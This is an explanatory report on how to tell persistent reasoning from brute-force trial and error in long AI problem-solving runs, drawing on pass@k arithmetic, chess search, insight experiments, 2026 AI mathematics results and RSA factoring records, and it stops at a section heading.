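# Telling persistent reasoning from brute-force trial and error in AI problem-solving

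## How AI systems work on a problem for hours or days

An AI system can work on one problem for hours or days before it gives an answer. It may reason about the problem, with each step narrowing what is left to consider, or it may test large numbers of possible answers until one works. Many systems do some of both. The final answer rarely shows which method produced it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a viscous fluid can break down when the motion starts out smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize for a solution in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a language model that can take actions such as running code, worked at the same time and produced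 the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. That is an average of 13 million tokens per agent, roughly the length of a hundred long books.

The agents may have worked out why the equations should break down and followed that understanding to a proof, or so many agents may have tried so many constructions that one was bound to succeed. Mathematicians have disagreed in the same way about other results. When a mathematician at Anthropic used one of the company's models to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomials, Terence Tao of UCLA judged it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". *Brute intelligence*, by benn, quotes Tao alongside the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said he would expect AI to find just this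 kind of result, a concise counterexample that people had missed because the search was a pain.

### A small puzzle

Which whole number from 0 to 99 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a remainder of 2 when divided by 7?

Each number from 0 to 99 is a *candidate*, or possible answer, and the hundred candidates together form the *search space*. Its size depends on how the candidates are written. A solver who wrote the three remainders instead of the number would face 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 combinations. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a candidate is correct. Here it consists of three divisions, and 23 is the only candidate that passes.

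An *attempt* is one run at the problem, from a fresh start until the solver succeeds, gives up or runs out of resources. A single attempt can test one candidate or a hundred. The *budget* limits an attempt, or a whole set of attempts, in tokens, money, time or number of candidates tested. The budget in money for the Navier–Stokes work is known only roughly. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one OpenAI used. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

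### Ways to spend more computation

*Test-time scaling* means giving a trained model more computation for a problem without training it further. The methods differ a good deal in what information carries over from one attempt to the next.

The simplest method is to let the model write for longer. Before its final answer, a reasoning model produces a *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works on the problem. Each new token depends on the earlier text that fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. On the puzzle, the model might propose 44, find that dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, note the failure and move on. The failure stays in the trace, where later steps can use it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this internal scaling, because the model itself adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty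 of the task.

Users can also run the same model many times from a fresh start and keep one result. The runs differ because models choose their words partly at random. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name for this method, best-of-N sampling. No information passes between runs, so the hundredth run can repeat the third's mistake exactly.

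*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such independent runs parallel sampling, as opposed to sequential sampling, where later computation relies on earlier results. A person can do sequential sampling by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price, an amateur who has worked on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh instance of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something workable. Only the text he hands over is kept from one round to the next. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) classes tree search as a combination of parallel and sequential sampling. Tree search grows several continuations from the same partial solution, scores them and extends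 the better ones. It keeps a tree of partial solutions and their scores.

An agent can work for longer than one context window lasts. It runs code, reads the output, edits files and decides what to do next, and this work eventually fills the window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explains that such agents work in separate sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the ones before. (A harness is the software around a model that feeds it text and carries out its actions.) The usual remedy is to keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Some harnesses also clear the window on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit. After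 a session ends or the window is cleared, the agent has only its notes to go on, so an approach it abandoned on the first day without recording it will look untried on the second.

Several agents can work on the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the system used 64 subagents in parallel to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory question that had been open for about 50 years, in just under an hour. A hundred agents can each work alone or form one team; Wang and colleagues also try ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Agents receive information from their teammates, but not from other teams unless someone passes it on.

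OpenAI's researchers guided the agents in the Navier–Stokes work. They gave different groups different versions of the question, asking some to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could exchange messages within their own group, and after some time the researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. When a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution.

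The last method is a loop that alters candidates and scores them again. A program keeps a pool of scored candidates. A model or a simple random rule changes one of them, a scoring program rates the new version, and the better candidates stay in the pool. Suppose in the puzzle that a number earns one point for each correct remainder, and that every change replaces one digit. The loop starts with 13, which earns one point. It changes the first digit and gets 53, which earns two. Changing the second digit gives 51, which earns one, so the loop drops it. Changing the first digit of 53 again gives 23, which earns three, and the loop stops. The pool records which candidates did well, but not why 51 failed or even that the loop tried it, unless the designer adds such a record.

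Long runs usually combine several of these methods. Each Navier–Stokes agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with its group.

### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Independent attempts are the one method whose chance of success follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts share nothing, the probability that two of them both fail is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the probability that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

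pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but success isn't certain because some sets of a hundred contain two or three successes and about 37% contain none.

| Attempts (*k*) | pass@k when *p* = 1% | pass@k when *p* = 0.1% |
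|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

When *p* is small, 1/*p* attempts always give about 63%. When *p* is zero, no number of attempts helps.

Remembering past guesses improves the odds in the puzzle. Someone who guesses a number from 0 to 99 at random, and forgets each guess, has a 1% chance every time and so a 63% chance of finding 23 within a hundred guesses. If they cross off each number after trying it, they are certain to find 23 within a hundred guesses. Their chance of success then rises with every failure, so the formula no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its notes, or to a team whose members talk to each other.

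Each problem has its own *p*, so putting an average *p* for a set of problems into the formula can give the wrong result. If a model never solves one problem and solves another in 2% of attempts, the average is 1%, and the formula gives 63% for a hundred attempts. The correct figures for the two problems are 0% and 87%, which average 43%. In practice, nobody knows *p* exactly. A tester who has run *n* attempts at a problem, *c* of them successful, can estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Two successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 78%.

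### Picking out the right answer

A pass@k of 63% means that the hundred answers probably include a correct one. With a verifier, the system can easily find it by checking each answer and keeping one that passes. Without a verifier, picking an answer at random has only a 1% chance of being right. Voting, which keeps the most common answer, works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. At 1% per attempt, the right answer appears about once in a hundred attempts, so any wrong answer that appears twice will beat it.

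Verifiers differ in how much they guarantee. A test suite for a computer program checks only the inputs its writers thought of, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A second chatbot that reads the first one's proof, as in Price's procedure, can miss an error. The strictest verifiers in common use are proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that every step of a proof follows. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and check it.

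Even then, people do some of the checking. Quanta Magazine notes that humans must make sure the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions the Lean community worked through: whether the hypothesis as written in Lean matches the one in the textbooks, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the right one, and whether any step passes only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematicians ran several proof checkers to guard against such bugs. All these checks concern the finished proof, and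 a verifier accepts a correct answer however the solver found it.

### Reasoning, trial and error, and recall

A solver can reach the answer 23 in at least three ways. The first is reasoning. The solver notices that the number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by both 3 and 7, so it must be 2 more than a multiple of 21. The only candidates are then 2, 23, 44, 65 and 86, and only 23 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Knowledge of the problem ruled out 95 of the hundred candidates before the solver tried any. The second way is trial and error, in which the solver tests each number in turn from 0 and reaches 23 on the twenty-fourth test. The third is *recall*, in which the solver has seen the puzzle before. It comes from a Chinese textbook at least fifteen centuries old, and many books on number theory print it with the answer. Recall here covers any solution, or most of one, that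 was already in a model's training data or in the literature.

Recall can look like discovery even to careful people. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who works with Price, posted a proof for problem 333 on a website that collects Erdős's problems. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The match alone doesn't show whether the model had absorbed the old argument or reached the result independently.

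One solution can also draw on more than one source. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the model behind the Jacobian counterexample combined a learned intuition with extensive computational search. In the Navier–Stokes case, much of the strategy had been published before the agents started. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the outside force their construction needed was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize. The agents' proof uses a smooth force. OpenAI's message and token totals do not show how much of that last step came from understanding the obstacle and how much from trying one construction after another.

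## What counts as brute force

In the narrow sense used in computer science, a brute-force program generates candidates one at a time and tests each, stopping when one passes or none remain. Programmers also call this exhaustive search, or generate and test. It needs only a first candidate, a rule for getting from each candidate to the next, and a verifier. If a finite search space contains a solution, the program will eventually find it, but the number of candidates tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem. Ten different letters can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, and twenty in 2.4 × 10^18. A program that checks a billion orders a second takes four thousandths of a second for ten letters and 77 years for twenty.

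Outside textbooks, people who say that an AI system brute-forced a problem usually mean that it tried many candidates with little thought, even if it didn't test every one. This report uses *brute force* in roughly that sense, to mean trying candidates in an order that uses little or no information about the problem or earlier failures. In *guided search*, the solver uses knowledge of the problem or the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next and what to leave out. Most real searches fall somewhere between the two, because solvers use such information to varying degrees.

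### From exhaustive search to learned guidance

In the eight queens puzzle, the task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and 92 placements work. If each queen can stand on any of the 64 squares, there are 64^8 candidates, about 281 trillion. The queens are all alike and can't share a square, which reduces the count to 4.4 billion. Two queens in the same row or column attack each other, so a solution must have exactly one in each, and only 40,320 candidates remain. A program that tests all 40,320 in order is still doing exhaustive search by the textbook definition, but nearly all of the reduction came from how the programmer described the candidates before the program tested any.

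Random sampling does not guarantee an answer, and it depends just as heavily on how the problem is described. A program that picks at random from the 4.4 billion placements succeeds about once in 48 million tries, compared with about once in 438 for a program that picks from the 40,320.

Pruning means discarding many candidates together. A backtracking program places one queen per row and backs up as soon as the newest queen is under attack. Once a queen is in the corner, the program never builds any board with a second queen on the same diagonal. It goes through only 2,057 boards, including the empty and half-finished ones, to find all 92 solutions.

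A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to work. For the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a good heuristic is to start with a queen in every column and keep moving an attacked queen to the square in its column where the fewest others attack it. Steven Minton and colleagues reported in 1992 that, from a reasonable starting layout, about 50 such moves were enough to solve the puzzle for a million queens on a million-by-million board.

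Further along the scale, a trained model proposes the candidates or scores them. Best-of-N sampling is hard to place on this scale. Its candidates are far from arbitrary, because each draws on what the model learned in training, but the runs are as independent of one another as a blind sampler's guesses.

### Two kinds of chess program

Chess programmers have worked at both ends of this scale since 1950, when Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories described the two basic designs, Type A and Type B, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). A Type A program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Hsu (2013) recounts in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess by C.E. Shannon* that this gives about 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side. Three moves by each side give a billion.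 At a microsecond per position, a very optimistic speed in 1950, the machine would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move, and it would still play badly.

A Type B program looks at fewer moves and follows them further. Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* quotes Shannon's advice to pursue forceful lines as far as possible, evaluate only positions where the play has settled down, and spend no time on "totally pointless variations". The rule for picking plausible moves sometimes threw out the one that mattered. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger, and most programs today are closer to Type A with some selective features.

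The label is harder to apply to the better algorithms. The main one is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now evaluating another. If the opponent has a reply to the new move that wins a queen, the new move is already worse, so the program can skip the other replies and still choose as well as a full search would. With 30 moves per position and three moves by each side, this reduces the number of final positions to examine from 729 million to about 54,000 in the best case. Chess programmers still called this brute force, although the program was excluding whole classes of candidates by valid argument.

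Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 a second, roughly a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. It still beat Stockfish, a conventional program that examined 60 million a second and was far stronger than Deep Blue had been. AlphaZero's neural network assigned a probability to each legal move. Its search spent most of its time on the more probable moves and adjusted the time spent on each based on what it found.

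The comparison somewhat understates AlphaZero's computation, because each of its evaluations needed far more arithmetic than one of Deep Blue's and the count leaves out training. AlphaZero played 44 million training games, with 800 simulated continuations for every move. If games averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, that makes about 3.5 trillion simulations. Deep Blue would have needed about five hours to examine that many positions. AlphaZero could be selective during play because it had already done an enormous amount of trial and error in training.

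### Trial and error, insight and blind variation

Psychologists argued over a similar contrast long before chess programs existed. In 1898 Edward Thorndike described shutting hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. It clawed and bit at everything until it made the right movement by accident, and over repeated trials it got out faster, though the improvement was gradual and irregular. Thorndike argued that a cat that understood the latch would have improved suddenly, and he concluded that the animals learned by trial and error, without reasoning. Each success made the useful movement more likely the next time, so the cats were not searching by brute force in the sense used here.

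Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913, objected that Thorndike's cats couldn't see how the latch worked, so they had nothing to reason about. He gave his animals problems with every part in view. In the best known, a chimpanzee called Sultan had two hollow canes, each too short to reach some fruit outside the bars. Sultan failed for over an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the canes, he happened to hold them end to end, pushed the thinner one into the thicker, and ran straight to the bars to pull in the fruit. Köhler took the sudden, smooth performance as a sign of insight. But it followed an hour of failures and a lucky alignment, so Sultan may have come upon the solution by chance and then understood how to use it.

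Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the contrast a matter of quantity. In the 1950s, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. They compared it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, a procedure that would generate all possible proofs in order. They chose the name because the procedure seemed to them about as sensible as setting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem, looking for earlier results that could lead to it.

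Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a safe to show how much a little information can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar working blindly would try, on average, about 50 billion billion of the 100^10 combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials separately, at about 50 tries each, or 500 in all. The burglar still uses trial and error on every dial. Simon concluded that human problem-solving, from the most blundering to the most insightful, consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity".

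Donald Campbell went further in a 1960 paper on creative thought, arguing that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, a process that produces variations, selects among them, and preserves the ones selected. A variation is "blind" in his sense if the solver produces it without already knowing whether it will work, and if a failed try doesn't by itself point to the right one. It need not be random. People and programs also use heuristics, which make some tries much better than others, but Campbell replied that the heuristics are themselves knowledge, which earlier blind variation must have produced.

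AlphaZero fits Campbell's account well, since millions of training games guide each of its selective searches. But the account applies to everything that succeeds. If guidance always counts as stored trial and error, then a program that tests every key in order and a mathematician who finds a proof in an afternoon are both doing blind variation, directly or indirectly. Campbell's thesis explains where guidance comes from, but to tell whether a particular search used any, one has to examine the search itself.

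### Three tests

A search is *selective* if the solver favoured some candidates for a reason connected to the problem. A search that succeeds after testing 50 candidates out of a billion was probably selective. But the total number of candidates depends on how someone wrote them down. In the remainder puzzle, reasoning cut the list to five numbers, and an observer who arrived at that point would see an exhaustive search of those five. So a count of candidates, or a refined version such as the effective branching factor, is meaningful only if we also state what the search space was and who made it that size.

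*Feedback* is present when earlier failures change later choices. This test is most useful for long runs, where a system has failures to learn from, but it can mislead in two ways. Crossing a wrong guess off a list counts as feedback, yet it rules out only one candidate, and few people would call that reasoning. A solver who sees the answer at once shows no feedback because there were no failures. How much a solver can learn from a failure is therefore more important than whether the solver reacted to it.

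*Exclusion* means ruling out a whole class of candidates by argument, without testing its members, as the step to multiples of 21 did in the remainder puzzle. An exclusion doesn't establish who produced the argument or whether it was sound, even though it looks like the best sign of reasoning. Alpha-beta pruning excludes moves millions of times in a program that people don't generally credit with understanding chess. The programmer supplied the argument, and the program only applies it. An argument can also be wrong and exclude the answer, as happened when the plausibility rules in early Type B programs dropped a winning move.

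### Cases that strain the tests

Suppose someone who knows nothing about remainders guesses 23 on the first try. They tested only one of the hundred candidates, the fewest possible, but they had no reason to prefer 23. Whether a search is selective depends on how the solver produces guesses, and one guess is very little evidence of that. More puzzles of the same kind would quickly show whether the solver was guessing blindly, because a blind guesser has a 1% chance of getting each one right on the first try and would get five in a row right about once in ten billion attempts.

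The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could check them one by one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of fewer than 2,000. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming, for each arrangement, that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can, so there is no smallest exception. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a proof that needed only 633 arrangements.

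Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem, and some still call it brute force. That description fits the last stage, where the computer checked every item on a finite list. But an argument was needed to reduce infinitely many maps to that list, and Appel and Haken repeatedly revised the rules that generated it when they found an arrangement they couldn't handle. It is reasonable to complain that people can't survey such a proof or learn much from it, but that complaint is about what the proof explains, not how Appel and Haken searched for it.

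Recall is harder to classify. A solver who has met the remainder puzzle before can immediately write 23 and the textbook argument. The tests for selectivity and exclusion are then both positive, even though the solver did no searching. The simplest way to separate recall from reasoning is to change the question. If the remainder on division by 3 is 1 instead of 2, the answer becomes 58. A solver who memorised the old answer will get this wrong, unlike one who can reason about remainders.

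Remembering the general method for a type of puzzle should not count against a solver, because almost all reasoning applies remembered methods. In recall, memory supplies most of the solution itself. What counts as "most" is open to dispute, as an experiment with pigeons shows. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, in separate sessions, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. They then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere in the cage. The birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box for a while, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. An observer who had not seen the training might have reported the kind of insight that Köhler saw in the chimpanzee Sultan, although the pigeons had already learned both parts and only the combination was new.

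Changing the question works less well for famous open problems, because a close variant may be just as hard as the original. The main check for these problems is a literature search, which can be inconclusive, as it was for Erdős problem 333.

### The RSA records

A language model with access to a computer can also write and run a program that tries every candidate. For the remainder puzzle, that takes a few lines of code and a hundred tests. The program searches by brute force, but the model made a sensible choice in using it, and only had to notice that a hundred tests take little computation. The factoring records of September 2026 involve a similar division of labour on a much larger scale.

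RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of one of them, RSA-260, without saying how he had found it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that Lu had sampled primes at random and divided RSA-260 by each until one left no remainder, seemingly without AI. That can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, and a machine that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10^29.

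Lu's write-up appeared a few days later. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu had used the general number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer. The sieve doesn't test possible factors. A small version of the idea can factor 1649. The square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1649, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80 squared. The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114 squared and 80 squared leave the same remainder. So 1649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 is 17 × 97.

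The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because they are products of very small primes. Factoring a large number requires collecting a huge number of values with that property, called relations, and then finding a set of them whose product is a square. For RSA-260, the program collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows. Collecting relations took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models), and Lu estimated the equivalent cost of the whole computation at about $414,000.

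Factoring RSA-260 takes far less work than real brute force would. Dividing *N* by every possible factor takes up to √*N* steps, as the programming notes *quadratic sieve* explain, and for RSA-260 that is more than 10^129. *New RSA number factored* rates a key of this size as about as secure as a 74-bit key for symmetric encryption, which an attacker could find by trying 2^74, or about 2 × 10^22, possibilities. Number theorists eliminated the extra work through mathematical reasoning, decades before anyone built the agents.

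Cognition's Devin agents sped the method up. They helped to move the computationally heavy parts of CADO-NFS, an existing open-source program, onto GPUs, tune its settings and organise the runs. Lu estimates that this made collecting relations about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work. The record was broken again sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number and states that he found them with Claude. Weis works at Anthropic, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes the hardware as idle GPUs. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude, like the Devin agents, adapted existing factoring software, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* classes both results as "faster engineering, not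 a math break".

The tests give different results for different parts of this work. The programs ruled out almost all possible factors without going through them. To find relations, they swept through huge ranges of numbers in a fixed pattern, and a number that yielded nothing had no effect on the rest of the sweep. That part comes closest to brute force, though the sieve uses arithmetic shortcuts to avoid dividing every number by every small prime. The agents searched among versions of the code and its settings. A slow version can show where the time goes, but a total of GPU-days or relations doesn't show how well the agents used that feedback. The result wasn't recalled either, because the factors weren't in the literature, although the method was.

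Agents can also look for improvements to the attack itself. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1024-bit keys, one for forging signatures and one for factoring the keys. The candidates there were ideas for an attack, so judging how selective the agents had been would require a record of the ideas they tried and dropped. The GPU-hours needed to carry out the finished attack would not measure that selectivity.

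### Model, system or method

Brute force is best treated as a property of a method applied to a particular set of candidates. The term describes a model poorly, because the same model can reason its way to 23 on one occasion and write a loop that tests all hundred numbers on another. It also describes a whole system poorly. The system that factored RSA-896 included a researcher, a language model, a decades-old algorithm and many GPUs, and they were not all searching for the same thing. Someone who calls that result brute force because it took 30 GPU-years is referring to the sweep for relations, while someone who calls it clever may mean the sieve, which Claude didn't invent, or the new GPU code, which Claude helped write.

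The label applies to a model only when the model itself produces the candidates, with little regard for the problem or for what has already failed. An agent that proposes one construction after another, each unrelated to the last, is searching by brute force even if it gives a long, fluent argument for each one. Judging whether this happened requires a record of the agent's proposals, in order, and of what it had learned by the time it made each one.

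## What persistence adds to repetition

*Search persistence* means continuing to work on one problem and using what earlier failures showed in later steps. An agent that changes its approach after two informative failures has persisted. Running for three days isn't enough if the agent makes the same mistake every hour, and neither is keeping a complete record of its proposals if the agent learns nothing from it.

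An old puzzle shows what a persistent solver carries forward from failed attempts. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver has to work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. The solver tries several layouts without success. If they record how each one failed, they will notice that whenever they fit 30 dominoes, the two uncovered squares have the same colour. This partial result gives them a smaller problem, which is to explain why the leftover squares never differ in colour. To solve it, they have to reformulate the problem and count colours instead of arranging dominoes. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. No layout can work, so the solver has good reason to stop searching.

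Less productive solvers can look just as busy as persistent ones. One who restarts clears the board and forgets the layout, as happens between runs in best-of-N sampling. One who loops keeps building the same layout. One who drifts starts at the edges, then tries a spiral, then the centre, and drops each idea before it has failed in a way the solver can learn from. Restarting can still be part of persistence if the solver keeps notes from earlier attempts, and it often helps when an early mistake has spoiled everything after it.

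### Success per unit of effort

When attempts are independent, the chance of success is the same after a hundred failures as it was at the start, but learning should raise it. In the remainder puzzle, crossing off wrong guesses raises the chance slowly, from 1% on the first guess to 2% on the fifty-first. Noticing the link to multiples of 21 raises it to 20% at once.

Plotting test results does not reliably show this rise, because the share of still-unsolved problems that a system solves with each further attempt or hour can go up or down without any change in the solver.

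Suppose a solver never learns and has a 50% chance per attempt on half the problems in a set and a 1% chance on the other half. It solves 25.5% of the problems on the first try. The remaining problems are mostly hard, so it solves only about 17% of them on the second try, 11% of those still unsolved on the third, and 1.1% on the tenth, even though it hasn't become worse at any problem. The same effect can hide real learning. If the first failure doubled the solver's chance on the hard problems to 2%, its success rate would still drop to about 18% on the second try.

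Running each problem several times reveals the mixture. If every problem had a 25.5% chance of being solved on each run, two runs at the same problem would both succeed 6.5% of the time. In the mixed set, both succeed 12.5% of the time because the successes are concentrated in the easy half.

A long proof creates the opposite error, making a solver that learns nothing appear to improve. If each attempt takes three hours and 10% of attempts succeed, the solver will have no successes in the first two hours and some in the third. Its hourly success rate rises only because the proof takes three hours to write.

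Comparing equal budgets avoids this. That solver succeeds at least once in ten fresh three-hour attempts 65% of the time. A single thirty-hour run has gained something from its earlier work only if its chance of success exceeds 65%. A more direct test would give one fresh copy of a model the notes from a failed run, give another fresh copy no notes, and compare their chances of solving the same problem.

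### Switching and wandering

Early reasoning models often left promising ideas too soon, a habit that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They tested two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and used another model to split each reasoning trace wherever the solver changed its approach, often at a word like "alternatively". On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, wrong answers were on average 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches. In one answer, QwQ had a workable idea within its first 411 tokens, then used about 7,270 more on 24 other ideas and ended with a guess.

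The comparison between right and wrong answers has the mixed-set problem, because wrong answers come mostly from harder problems and the models switched more often as problems became harder. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same two patterns in other models, so the patterns are probably real, but they don't show that switching caused the errors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had dropped good ideas or never had any. They showed judge models each idea together with the correct answer, and asked whether the idea could lead to that answer. Over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that the judges accepted. In a trial of the method, however, the judges also accepted 18% of the ideas that had led to wrong answers. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an answer with ten useless ideas would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a good one.

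Their other experiment is more convincing because it changed the models' behaviour. For the first 600 tokens of each idea, they lowered the probability of words that signal a switch to another idea. QwQ's accuracy on the AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words, yet its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and prompting it to complete every idea lowered its accuracy slightly. Early switching made QwQ miss some correct answers, but seems to have had little effect on the stronger model's accuracy.

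In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) looked at whether models cover a search space properly. They call an exploration systematic if every step is legal, if it reaches a solution, and if removing any step would break the path or lose a solution or dead end. Under this strict definition, a careful search that runs out of budget before reaching a solution is not systematic.

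They use a simple model to show how wandering can stay hidden. Suppose that reaching a solution takes *d* two-way choices in a row, that *m* of the 2^*d* end points are solutions, and that the solver has enough time to visit everything. A systematic solver always succeeds. A wandering solver overlooks some branches and everything beyond them. If *q* is the probability that it doesn't overlook a given branch, its chance of success is

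1 − (1 − *q*^(*d* − 1))^*m*.

With *q* at 95% and ten solutions, the wanderer succeeds more than 99.9% of the time when *d* is 10, 57% when *d* is 50, and 6% when *d* is 100. It would therefore score nearly perfectly on a benchmark of short problems.

Lu and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, tasks with known procedures and making them write their steps in a format that a program could check. In one task, the model had to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model cycled through the same two failing expressions 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Another kept retesting 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. When the task was to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all six models missed a larger share as the list got longer, and the smaller models got worse faster.

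The listing task tests thoroughness more than persistence. It has no obstacle to understand, and a short program is the sensible way to do it. The repeated expressions are more relevant to persistence, because each model had already written down the failure it then repeated.

### Effort on puzzles that are too hard

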